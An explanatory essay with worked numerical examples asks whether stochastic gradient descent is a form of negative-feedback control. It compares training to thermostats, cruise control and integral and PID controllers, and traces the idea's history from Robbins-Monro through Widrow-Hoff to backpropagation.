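# Stochastic gradient descent as error-correcting feedback on an explicitly computed loss

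## What are negative feedback, a loss and gradient descent?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of finding good values for them. Engineers train nearly all networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A computer measures how wrong the network's outputs are, calculates which small change to each number would make them less wrong, makes those changes and repeats the process, often hundreds of thousands of times.

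Described like that, training looks like negative feedback, the principle by which a thermostat keeps a room warm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback central to cybernetics, the study of self-regulating mechanisms, which he named in 1948. He later counted evolution by natural selection as a feedback process too. Training seems to fit the description more literally than evolution does, because in training a computer actually calculates an error. Whether it does fit depends on what a feedback loop must contain.

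### The parts of a feedback loop

The usual teaching example, and the one in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, is a house with a gas furnace and a thermostat. The controlled quantity is the room temperature, which a sensor in the thermostat measures. The dial is set to 65°F, which is the reference, or set point, the value that the loop drives the measured temperature toward. The thermostat compares the two temperatures, and the difference between them is the error signal. If the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Heat now enters the house faster than it leaks out, so the air warms up and the sensor's next measurement is higher.

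That last link makes the arrangement a loop, because the correction changes the quantity whose measurement triggered it. The loop is negative because the change opposes the departure from 65, so a cold room gets heat. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that the furnace lit whenever the room was too warm, the loop would have the same parts, but the temperature would keep moving away from 65 instead of returning to it. Even a correctly wired thermostat does not hold the room at exactly 65. The furnace runs until the room is slightly too warm and lights again once the room is slightly too cold, so the temperature cycles around the reference.

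Negative feedback is a loop in which a measured departure from a reference causes a change that reduces the departure. Some engineers use "feedback" much more loosely. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) apply it to any two systems that change over time and influence each other, including ecosystems and the global climate. The stricter definition requires a reference and an error, and it is open to doubt whether training has them.

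A feedback system can correct an error without computing it as a number. Åström and Murray also describe the centrifugal governor, which steadied the speed of steam engines from the 1780s. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward, and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows and the balls fall back. This keeps the speed roughly constant, although no part of the governor computes the difference between the actual and desired speeds. A digital controller does compute this difference and stores it in memory.

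A feedback loop also acts only on its sensor's reading. Pearson includes a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who had to keep a thermometer below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot while the employee kept the reading below the limit by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

The alternative to closing the loop is open-loop control, which Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, sums up as "make a plan and execute it". Suppose a car has cruise control, and each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to its speed while each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. With throttle u and slope s, the speed is y = 10u − 5s. An open-loop controller with target speed r sets u = r/10 without measuring the car's speed. If the target is 65 mph, the car goes exactly 65 mph on a flat road but only 60 mph on a 1% hill.

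A closed-loop controller sets the throttle from the error instead, say u = 10(r − y). Substituting this into the equation for the speed gives y = (100r − 5s)/101, so the same hill now slows the car by only 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph. The closed loop also holds the speed better when the engine model is wrong. If each degree of throttle adds only 8 mph, the open-loop car goes 52 mph on the flat, while the closed-loop car goes 64.2 mph.

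Feedback can leave a persistent error, and it can become unstable. With the engine exactly as specified, the closed-loop car settles below its target speed, at about 64.4 mph on level ground, because this controller produces throttle only when there is an error. Integral control, which acts on the error accumulated over time, removes the shortfall. Strengthening the correction also shrinks it, but if the correction is too strong, the loop overcorrects and becomes unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

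### Holding a value and seeking a minimum

Thermostats and cruise controls hold a quantity at a value chosen in advance. Other machines have to find the best setting because nobody knows it beforehand. In 1951 the engineers Draper and Li published a way for a controller to find the ignition timing at which a combustion engine delivered the most power.

Engineers call this extremum seeking. Tan, Moase and colleagues, in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, trace it to Maurice Leblanc, a French engineer who wanted to pass electricity from an overhead line to a tram without contact. As the gap between line and tram changed, so did the electrical setting that gave the most power. Leblanc proposed a mechanism to follow that setting, though he may never have built it. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) contrasts this kind of task with "tracking a setpoint".

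The two tasks differ in how much a single measurement reveals. A thermostat can calculate from one temperature reading how far the room is from the target and in which direction. One reading of engine power does not show how far the engine is from its peak, if at all, or whether the timing is too early or too late.

So the controller experiments. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compares this to a cook who adds a little salt, tastes the soup and decides what to do next. The classic method adds a small, steady wobble to the setting. If power rises when the setting rises, a higher setting is better, and if power falls, a lower one is. Multiplying the output by the wobble and averaging over a full cycle gives a number roughly proportional to the slope of the curve at the current setting. Tan and colleagues show that the setting then drifts uphill, on average, at a rate proportional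 to that slope. The drift stops at the peak, where the slope is zero. To minimize a quantity such as fuel use, the same method works with the sign reversed.

An optimum in the middle of a smooth curve is therefore known beforehand to have a slope of zero, even when its location and height are unknown. Calling training a feedback process raises the question of whether a slope of zero can serve as the target, as 65°F does in a thermostat.

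### Loss, gradient and the update

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns an output. The output also depends on a list of adjustable numbers w, called parameters or weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, which the model has to turn into a single number, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A training example is one picture with its correct label.

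The loss measures how wrong the model is. For one example with input x and correct answer y, a simple choice is half the squared difference, ½(y − f(x; w))², where f(x; w) is the model's output with weights w. Averaging this over all the training examples gives the loss on the whole training set, L(w). Fleuret's *Stochastic gradient descent* sums the losses instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale. The examples stay fixed during training, so L depends only on the weights. We can picture L as a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting.

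The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of slopes of this landscape at the current position, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The arrow means "replace the old value with", and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model has one weight and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)². At w = 5, the loss and the slope are both 4. With η = 0.1, one step moves the weight to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. With η = 1.1, the step overshoots the minimum at w = 3 and moves the weight to 0.6, so the loss rises to 5.76.

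Hanada pictures someone searching for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness, using only a ball. The searcher lets the ball roll a little way, stops it, and lets it roll again. This works because a small step changes the loss by about −η|∇L|², where |∇L|² is the sum of the squared slopes, so a small enough step always lowers the loss unless every slope is zero. But the ball may not reach the lowest point of the landscape. It can stop in a local minimum, a dip that is lower than its surroundings but higher than some point elsewhere.

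Computing the exact gradient requires running the model on every training example for every step, which takes too much computation to be practical on large datasets. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million pictures. Training took 450,000 updates with 256 pictures each. Using the full dataset for each of those updates would have taken 5,000 times as much computation. Stochastic gradient descent therefore estimates the gradient from a small random subset, called a minibatch, and draws a new one for every step.

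The difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient on all the data is called the gradient noise. The noise averages to zero over random draws, so the steps go in the right direction on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the minibatch size. Far from a minimum, the noise hardly matters. Near a minimum, the true gradient is close to zero but the noise generally isn't, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep jittering around the minimum.

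A test in Dive into Deep Learning shows this jitter. The task was to predict the noise of an aerofoil from 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements, with a model simple enough that a formula gives the exact minimum of its loss. SGD started at that minimum, with ten examples per step, and moved away from it. The loss settled about 0.004 above the lowest possible value at a learning rate of 0.05, and about 0.002 above it at half that rate, close to what the theory predicts. Lowering the learning rate gradually during training makes the jitter fade away. The jitter also vanishes at a minimum where the model fits every example perfectly, because each example's own gradient is zero there.

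### Natural selection

Natural selection also improves things by repetition, but through a different mechanism. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the core of the standard accounts as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses Darwin's example of wolves, which shows how these combine. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey, and so tend to survive and leave more offspring, which inherit their long legs. Long legs become more common in each generation, and over many generations the same process can build something as intricate as an eye. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the variation does not have to be random, though selection explains less when it is not. These conditions include neither an ideal leg length nor a measurement of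 how far a wolf falls short of it, and their absence matters under some philosophical criteria for goal-directedness.

### Two questions about training

Whether training is error-correcting feedback and whether it reduces the quantity its designers wrote down are separate questions. Error-correcting feedback has a measured quantity, a reference and a correction that feeds into the next measurement, as in the thermostat. For a model as simple as the aerofoil one, a computer can find the minimum of the loss with a single formula, which reduces exactly the right quantity without a feedback loop. The cruise control does use feedback, but with its reference at 65 it settles at 64.4, so an observer who tried to infer the reference from the car's behaviour alone would get it wrong.

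The function L that designers choose as the measure of error, and whose gradient training uses, is the stated loss. The effective objective is the function, if there is one, whose minimisation best describes what training actually does. (Whether the stated loss captures what the designers really wanted is a further matter, and the man with the thermometer under the tap is a warning about it.)

Some imperfections in training don't call for a separate effective objective. In the aerofoil test, the weights jitter around the minimum of the stated loss, and the simplest description is that SGD minimises that loss imprecisely. Hanada gives a hypothetical case that is harder to describe this way. If several of the dog pictures show huskies in snow, there may be a local minimum at which the model has learned that snow means dog. Gradient descent on the full dataset can get stuck there, but SGD can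 escape because that minimum disappears from the loss whenever a minibatch contains none of the snowy pictures.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of preference implicit regularization because it comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term in the stated loss. If the preference is systematic, adding a penalty to the stated loss might give a function that better predicts where training ends up. That function would be the effective objective. But such a function might not exist if the preference depends on the path that training takes in a way that no single loss function can reproduce.

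## How does one training step turn an error into a change in the weights?

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the computer runs the network on an example to get an output. It then compares the output with the correct answer, called the target. In the backward pass, it calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent uses these slopes to update the weights. With a minibatch, the computer averages each weight's slope over the examples before making the update.

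### The error at the output

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Suppose the model is given "The cat sat on the", the next word in the text is "mat", and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens: "sofa", "mat" and "moon". (Real vocabularies are thousands of times larger.) The network's last layer gives each token a score, called a logit. Let the logits be 2 for "sofa", 1 for "mat" and 0 for "moon".

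The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the logit of token j. The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665 for "sofa", 0.245 for "mat" and 0.090 for "moon". The target y is 1 for "mat" and 0 for the other two. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Here that is −ln 0.245 ≈ 1.408. The loss would be zero if the probability of "mat" were 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

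To find the slopes, we can put the softmax formula into the loss. If c is the correct token, the result is

L = −z_c + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising any logit z_j slightly makes the second term grow at the rate exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is just p_j. Raising the correct token's logit also makes the first term fall at a rate of 1. So the slope is p_j for a wrong token and p_c − 1 for the correct one. Since y is 0 for wrong tokens and 1 for the correct token, one formula covers both:

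∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j

The error signal at the output is the prediction minus the target. In the example it is 0.665 for "sofa", −0.755 for "mat" and 0.090 for "moon". If we could adjust the logits directly, a step of size 1 would subtract these errors and give logits of 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. The probability of "mat" would rise from 0.245 to 0.551, and the loss would fall from 1.408 to 0.596. The error for "mat" would then be −0.449, so the next correction would be smaller.

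Other losses produce a similar signal. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) covers losses that depend only on the correct token's probability, p_c, and never rise as p_c rises. For all of them, the slope at the logits is p − y multiplied by a factor that depends on the loss. The factor is 1 for cross-entropy and p_c for the loss 1 − p_c, which would give our model a correction only about a quarter as large for the same mistake. For a single example, the choice among these losses changes the size of the push on the logits but not its direction.

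### Carrying the error back to the weights

The logits are outputs, so training can change them only by changing the weights that produce them. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to any weight in the network. The rates of change along each route from the weight to the loss are multiplied together, and the products are added.

Suppose the three logits come from a small network with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With the weights in the table below, the hidden units' values are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, and the logits are again 2, 1 and 0.

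The slope for a weight leading into a logit is the error at that logit times the value of the hidden unit the weight comes from. For example, the weight from h₂ to "mat" has a slope of −0.755 × 2 = −1.51.

The hidden units have no targets, so the computer cannot find their errors by subtraction. It adds up the output errors instead, each multiplied by the weight that connects the hidden unit to that output:

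- For h₁, the sum is 0.665 × 0 + (−0.755) × (−1) + 0.090 × 2 = 0.935. The error is large and positive because h₁ holds "mat" down and pushes "moon" up, so the loss would fall if h₁ were lower.
- For h₂, the sum is 0.665 × 1 + (−0.755) × 1 + 0.090 × (−1) = −0.180. This unit raises "sofa" and "mat" equally, so most of its effect cancels out.

The slope for a weight leading into a hidden unit is that unit's error times the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ten weights change as follows:

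| Connection | Old weight | Slope | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 1 | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −1 | 0.94 | −1.09 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 1 | −0.36 | 1.04 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| h₁ to "sofa" | 0 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| h₂ to "sofa" | 1 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| h₁ to "mat" | −1 | −0.76 | −0.92 |
| h₂ to "mat" | 1 | −1.51 | 1.15 |
| h₁ to "moon" | 2 | 0.09 | 1.99 |
| h₂ to "moon" | −1 | 0.18 | −1.02 |

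With the new weights, the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.520, and the loss is 0.654. All ten corrections came from the same three output errors, but they differ because each weight affects the output through its own path. If a hidden unit's sum had been negative, small changes to the weights leading into it would have left its output at zero, so those weights would have had slopes of zero for this example.

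In a deeper network, the computer repeats the procedure layer by layer. In this process, called backpropagation, it uses the errors of one hidden layer to calculate the errors of the layer below it, until it reaches the input.

### The loss value is optional

The ten corrections used the probabilities, the target, the values of the inputs and hidden units, and the weights, but not the loss itself, 1.408. Adding 5 to the loss at every setting of the weights would not change any of the slopes, so training would go exactly as before. Training programs usually calculate the loss anyway, mostly to log it so that engineers can see whether training is going well.

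Some methods do need the value of the loss. Hanada first trains a network of nine parameters by shifting each parameter slightly in turn, recalculating the loss, and dividing the change in the loss by the shift to estimate the slope. Each step takes ten evaluations of the loss, and a network with a billion weights would need a billion and one. Like extremum seeking, this method finds slopes by experiment. Backpropagation can skip the experiments because the formula for the network is known, and it gets every slope from one forward and one backward pass.

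Training follows the error the software computes, even when rounding makes it inconsistent with the exact mathematical loss. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, consider a model whose logits are 9 for the correct answer and −9 for each of two wrong ones. The true loss is about 0.00000003. But 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish 1.00000003 from 1, so standard software computes both the loss and the correct answer's error as exactly zero. It still computes small positive errors for the wrong answers. As a result, the logged loss is zero, but the update still pushes the wrong answers down, with no matching push up for the correct one.

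These leftovers are tiny, but they can matter with Adam, a popular variant of SGD that divides each weight's slope by a running average of its recent size. While the errors round to zero, that average shrinks. If the prediction for an example then becomes slightly less certain, its error returns, Adam divides the resulting slope by a very small number, and the weights take a very large step. Barron and colleagues trained a network to give the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. With the standard code, its accuracy on unseen problems rose to 61% and then fell to 23%. With code that uses the same loss formula but avoids the rounding, its accuracy reached 85%.

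### What "explicitly computed" means

Calling the loss "explicitly computed" is therefore slightly imprecise. Engineers write the loss as an explicit formula, and the computer calculates its slopes at the current weights, but calculating the loss's value on a minibatch is optional. The updates should reduce L(w), the loss on the whole training set, yet most training runs never calculate it, for the same reason that they use minibatches.

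Code from Barron and colleagues makes the separation visible. It trains a "student" network to match the probabilities of a "teacher" network. One part of the code calculates a loss to report, another calculates p − y by a more accurate method, and the last line attaches this gradient to the reported number. Replacing the reported loss with a constant would leave the student's training unchanged. (In reinforcement learning, the number that programmers call the loss may not even measure performance.)

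The errors don't even have to be computed directly from the probabilities. *Noise-Enabled Event-Domain Computing for Memristive Neural Hardware* (2026) considers a network that picks one answer at random, according to its softmax probabilities, and subtracts the target from that pick. In our example, it would pick "sofa" 66.5% of the time, which gives errors of 1 for "sofa" and −1 for "mat". If it picked "mat", all the errors would be zero. The expected values of these errors are exactly 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, so the correction is right on average.

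Training needs some error signal, exact or noisy. In ordinary training on a computer, this signal is a number in memory, so in this respect training resembles a digital controller more than a steam engine's governor.

### Where the rule came from

The statisticians Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the setting x at which a noisy response has a chosen average, α. The experimenter does not know the curve that relates setting to response, and can only try a setting, observe a response y and choose the next setting:

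x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n(α − y_n)

Robbins and Monro's applications included tests with only two outcomes, response or no response. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, for instance, one sets α to ½, lowers the dose after each response and raises it after each non-response. They proved that x converges to the right value, under certain conditions, if the step sizes a_n shrink roughly like 1/n.

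Their rule adjusts the setting according to the target minus the measurement, as a thermostat might, but they don't describe it as error correction or feedback, and it involves no loss. SGD has the same form if the noisy measurement is the slope of the loss on a minibatch and the target, α, is zero.

The electrical engineers Widrow and Hoff (1960) already used the language of feedback in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, which described a machine called Adaline. Adaline had 16 toggle switches for entering a pattern and 17 adjustable weights, one for each switch and one for a constant input. It classified a pattern by its weighted sum. During training, an operator entered a pattern, read the difference between the desired output and the weighted sum on a meter, and adjusted every weight by a seventeenth of that error, in whichever direction reduced it. The error for that pattern was then zero,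 and the operator went on to the next one. A person therefore completed the feedback loop by hand, though the routine required "no thought on the part of the operator".

Widrow and Hoff called adaptation a "performance feedback process". They also used "error" in two senses. One was the difference on the meter. The other was the error signal "in the feedback control sense", by which they meant the gradient of the mean squared error. In earlier adaptive systems, engineers had estimated this gradient by varying a setting and comparing measurements of the mean squared error. Adaline did not need those measurements. If the error is ε = d − Σ_j a_j s_j, where d is the desired output, a_j are the weights and s_j are the inputs, then

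∂(ε²)/∂a_j = −2 s_j ε

The slope is the error on the meter times the input, with a factor of −2. Widrow and Hoff wrote that the machine could obtain derivatives "without squaring and averaging and without actual differentiation". This became known as the least-mean-squares rule. But in one experiment, in which Adaline learned to recognise six patterns of the letters T, G and F, they read the errors for all six patterns after each adjustment and plotted the sum of their squares. They used the sum only to draw a learning curve, which is still how the loss value is used in most training runs.

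The rule worked for a single layer, where every unit had a desired output. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, recall that the Stanford group tried and failed to find rules for several adjustable layers, and turned to signal processing instead. One difficulty was that units inside a network often have no error signal of their own. Adaline's hard threshold was another. Its output jumps from −1 to +1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the chain rule passes no gradient back through it.

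Backpropagation solved the problem by using smooth units. Paul Werbos published it in his 1974 doctoral dissertation, which few people noticed, and David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. Widrow and Lehr add that mathematicians had propagated errors backward through nonlinear systems long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks, and that the technique was common in optimal control.

Backpropagation became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The paper defines "total error" as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, and its backward pass starts from the unsquared difference. A longer 1985 report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describes an "error signal" that passes back to each unit, and says of the output and its target, "If there is no difference,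 no learning takes place."

Their output units squashed each sum into a value between 0 and 1, so the difference between output and target was multiplied by the slope of the squashing function, which is o(1 − o) for an output o. An output of 0.99 that should have been 0 sent back a signal of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope factor cancels, so a confident mistake produces a large error signal.

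Rumelhart and colleagues also altered the error by hand when they trained a network on 100 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees. Pushing outputs all the way to 0 or 1 takes very large weights, so they treated the error as zero once an output that should be on exceeded 0.8, or one that should be off fell below 0.2. Within those margins the squared error was still above zero, but it no longer contributed to the corrections. The trained network correctly answered the four questions the researchers had held back.

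Hasan and Holleman's *Training Neural Networks Using the Property of Negative Feedback* (2021) derives gradient descent as a special case of a negative-feedback circuit. The 1986 paper has "errors" in its title but does not describe training as feedback.

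## Is gradient descent a feedback controller?

Control theorists have since described gradient descent as a feedback loop, which the 1986 paper did not do. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) splits the algorithm into two connected parts. One computes the gradient at the current weights, and the other uses that gradient to compute the next weights, which go back to the first.

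Engineers call the system being controlled the plant and whatever acts on it the controller. In *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, Hu and Lessard (2017) treat the gradient calculation as the plant and the training algorithm as a controller that drives the gradient to zero. In *Advanced Simplicity*, the blog notes for a graduate course on feedback, Recht (2026) writes, "Gradient descent is literally integral control!"

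### Integral control

The cruise control described earlier used proportional control, which left the car at 64.4 mph instead of 65. Early steam-engine governors had the same fault. Recht credits James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper *On Governors* with showing that some form of integral control would fix it.

An integral controller adds a fraction of each error to the throttle and keeps the result:

u ← u + k(r − y)

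The same car has speed y = 10u − 5s, and its controller uses k = 0.05. The car is doing 65 mph on the flat, with u = 6.5, when it meets a 1% hill and slows to 60. The controller adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the throttle, which brings the speed to 62.5. The next correction brings it to 63.75, and the error keeps halving until the car is back at 65 with u = 7. The controller needs no information about the hill, because it keeps changing the throttle until the error is zero.

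Gradient descent has the same form, with the weights in place of the throttle, the gradient in place of the speed, and zero as the reference:

w ← w + η(0 − ∇L(w))

At any step, the weights equal their initial values minus η times the sum of all the gradients so far, so they can stop changing only where the gradient is zero. That is why Recht, in *The Best Things in Life Are Model Free*, writes that integral control, like gradient descent, "can never give you the wrong answer".

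The equations match exactly, but they divide the system in an unfamiliar way. A thermostat's plant is the house, which has memory because it stores heat. Here the plant is the gradient calculation, which stores nothing between steps. All the memory is in the weights, which are part of the controller. The prediction errors p − y are inside the plant, and the controller receives only the gradient. Control theorists have long studied loops like this one, whose plant is a fixed nonlinear function, as the Lur'e problem.

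Proofs that this loop is stable can use the value of the loss, even though that value is not a signal in the loop. To show that a loop is stable, control theorists often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. Recht notes in the 2026 lecture that the loss itself can serve as the Lyapunov function for gradient descent.

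### Zero gradient is not zero loss

Suppose "The cat sat on the" occurs four times in the training text, followed three times by "mat" and once by "sofa". The model does best by giving "mat" a probability of 0.75 and "sofa" 0.25. The error for "mat" is then −0.25 on three of the examples and +0.75 on the fourth, so the average error is zero and the feedback loop has nothing left to correct, even though the average loss is still 0.56 and every prediction is still partly wrong.

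In that case the loss is at least as low as it can go, but a gradient of zero doesn't guarantee even that. Consider a network with two weights in series, a and b, so that an input of 1 gives the output ab, and let the target be 1. The loss is ½(1 − ab)², and its slopes are −b(1 − ab) for a and −a(1 − ab) for b. With both weights at zero, both slopes are zero, although the output is wrong by 1. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if the two weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. With a small learning rate, gradient descent that starts from a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 settles at the saddle. Gradient descent can also stop at poor local minima, like the one where snow means dog.

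The same network shows a problem with calling zero gradient the reference. If gradient descent starts from a = b = 0.1 instead, it moves away from the saddle towards a = b = 1, where the output is correct. The size of each slope rises from 0.099 to about 0.385 before falling to zero, so the departure from the supposed reference grows for part of the way, even though the loss falls throughout. The gradient is also zero at the top of a hill in the loss landscape, and any small displacement from there grows with every step. Gradient descent is therefore negative feedback on the gradient only where the landscape curves upwards, and is positive feedback where it curves downwards.

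Much of the control literature avoids this difficulty, typically by assuming that the gradient points away from a single minimum everywhere, so that each small step leads back towards it. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (Moalemi and Forbes, 2026) shows why its analysis also needs the gradient not to become arbitrarily small far from the minimum. The function x²/(x² + 1) has its only minimum at x = 0, where its value is 0. At x = 10 its value is 0.99, close to its upper limit of 1, but its slope is only 0.002. The error signal can therefore be almost zero even when the weights are very far from the minimum. The loss landscapes of neural networks generally break these assumptions, so the theorems describe training near a minimum better than they describe the route to it.

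### The learning rate as the strength of the correction

Close to a smooth minimum, a loss looks like a parabola, and the behaviour of the loop is easy to work out. Let there be one weight with its minimum at w*, and let

L(w) = ½ · 4 · (w − w*)²

The 4 is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is 4(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent multiplies the deviation w − w* by 1 − 4η. If something knocks the weight 1 unit above the minimum, what follows depends on the learning rate:

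| Learning rate η | Factor per step | Deviation after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6, 0.36, −0.216 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4, 1.96, −2.744 |

On a quadratic loss with curvature 4, a learning rate η between 0.25 and 0.5 makes the weight overshoot the minimum at each step but still converge to it. Above 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last. For curvature c, the deviation shrinks only if η is positive and below 2/c. A negative η would make the feedback positive, pushing the weight further from the minimum at each step.

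A network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, Lessard and colleagues' condition amounts to requiring that 1 − ηc lie between −1 and 1 in every direction, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature in that direction. The largest curvature therefore limits η, and the smallest usually determines how long training takes. Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 0.04. At η = 0.25, the deviation in the steep direction vanishes in one step, but in the shallow direction it shrinks by only 1% a step and needs almost 690 steps to fall to a thousandth of its initial size. The best fixed learning rate, about 0.495, halves that to about 345 steps. This rate is just under the limit of 0.5, and Hu and Lessard note that gradient descent tuned this way is fragile when the gradient is noisy.

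*Tannenbaum's Gain-Margin Optimization Meets Polyak's Heavy-Ball Algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of gain margin, the range over which the strength of a plant's response can vary before the loop becomes unstable. In gradient descent, that strength is the curvature. With η = 0.1, our example would stay stable if the curvature rose from 4 to anything below 20. This matters for neural networks because their curvature changes as the weights change. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) begins with gradient descent oscillating on a quadratic whose curvature is too high. In real networks, the sharpness often climbs during training until it hovers near 2/η.

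Engineers tune training loops and feedback controllers in much the same way. A common approach in training is to find the largest learning rate that doesn't diverge and set everything else from there. Recht compares this with rules from the 1940s in which an engineer turns up a controller's gain until the system oscillates. Some researchers automate the tuning with a second loop. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a controller adjusts the learning rate in response to the training loss. The value of the loss, otherwise optional, is required in that design because the outer loop uses it as its measurement.

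### Momentum and PID control

The most common industrial controller is the PID controller, which responds to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate at which the error is changing (derivative). Several popular training methods turn out to be controllers of this family. One is gradient descent with momentum, or the heavy-ball method, which repeats a fraction β of the previous step:

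w_(n+1) = w_n − η∇L(w_n) + β(w_n − w_(n−1))

With β = 0.9, a gradient that stays the same for many steps eventually has ten times its usual effect because the repeated steps add up, while one that changes sign at every step has only about half. Hu and Lessard recognise this as integral control plus a lag compensator, a standard filter that strengthens slow signals and weakens fast ones. On the loss with curvatures 4 and 0.04, the best-tuned heavy-ball method needs roughly 35 steps, compared with 345 for gradient descent. Nesterov's method, a variant that measures the gradient a little further along in the direction of travel, also responds to the change in the gradient from one step to the next, which is derivative control.

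Wu and colleagues explain why 35 is about the best possible. They treat the unknown curvature, which may be anything from 0.04 to 4, as uncertainty about the system being controlled, and ask which controller converges fastest while handling the whole range. Allen Tannenbaum solved the underlying problem in the early 1980s, and the solution is the heavy-ball method. A repeating schedule of different step sizes does no better, because the limit comes from a delay in feedback. The algorithm has to choose the next weights before it can measure the gradient there. Implicit methods avoid this limit by solving an equation for the next weights that includes the gradient at those weights, but each step takes more computation.

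The heavy-ball method gains speed but loses robustness. On a quadratic with curvature 4 and β = 0.9, it is stable at any learning rate below 0.95. For losses that need not be quadratic but whose slope stays within comparable bounds, Moalemi and Forbes can guarantee convergence only at learning rates below about 0.0026. The method can actually fail on such losses, as Lessard and colleagues showed by constructing a convex function of one variable on which it never reaches the minimum when tuned as for a quadratic.

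The type of controller that gradient descent is said to be is partly a matter of convention. *Using Laplace Transform To Optimize the Hallucination of Generation Models* (2026) calls plain SGD a proportional controller and SGD with momentum a proportional-integral one, while Hu and Lessard call gradient descent purely integral. Both descriptions are correct, because the change in the weights is proportional to the latest gradient, and the weights themselves, apart from their starting values, are proportional to the sum of the gradients so far. The choice of label does not affect where the weights can settle.

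### Learning rules as plans

Optimal control, another part of control theory, yields the same update without a set point. It looks for the course of action that minimizes a total objective. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) applies this method to movement over the loss landscape. In its simplest case, the objective for a single step Δ is a movement penalty, Δ²/(2η), plus the change in loss predicted from the current slope. In our example, with the weight 1 above the minimum, the slope is 4. At η = 0.1 the objective is 5Δ² + 4Δ, which is lowest at Δ = −0.4, the step that gradient descent takes. A larger learning rate reduces the penalty for a step of a given size.

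Vastola and colleagues then add up the costs over a future path, giving later costs less weight. The best path follows gradient descent when later costs count for very little, and momentum appears when they count for more. Adam-like methods, which scale each weight's step separately, follow if the learner is also assumed not to see the landscape and has to infer its shape from past gradients. For a landscape with two valleys, they compute a path that leaves the shallower valley and ends in the deeper one, even though the loss rises on the way.

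Computing that path meant minimising the total cost using the landscape between the valleys, but gradient descent has only the slope at its current position. The derivation therefore shows that a planner that almost ignores the future would do gradient descent, not that ordinary training plans anything. The same arithmetic can be read as a regulator with a reference of zero or as a very short-sighted minimiser of loss plus movement. For plain gradient descent, both readings predict exactly the same weights, so if the choice between them matters, it must be for some other reason.

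### When the measured gradient is wrong

If a software fault adds 0.4 to every gradient on the earlier parabola with curvature 4, the algorithm receives 4(w − w*) + 0.4. At η = 0.1, a weight that starts exactly at the minimum moves to 0.04 below it, then 0.064, then 0.0784, and settles 0.1 below, where the true slope of −0.4 cancels the added 0.4. Neither more training nor a smaller learning rate changes where the weight settles.

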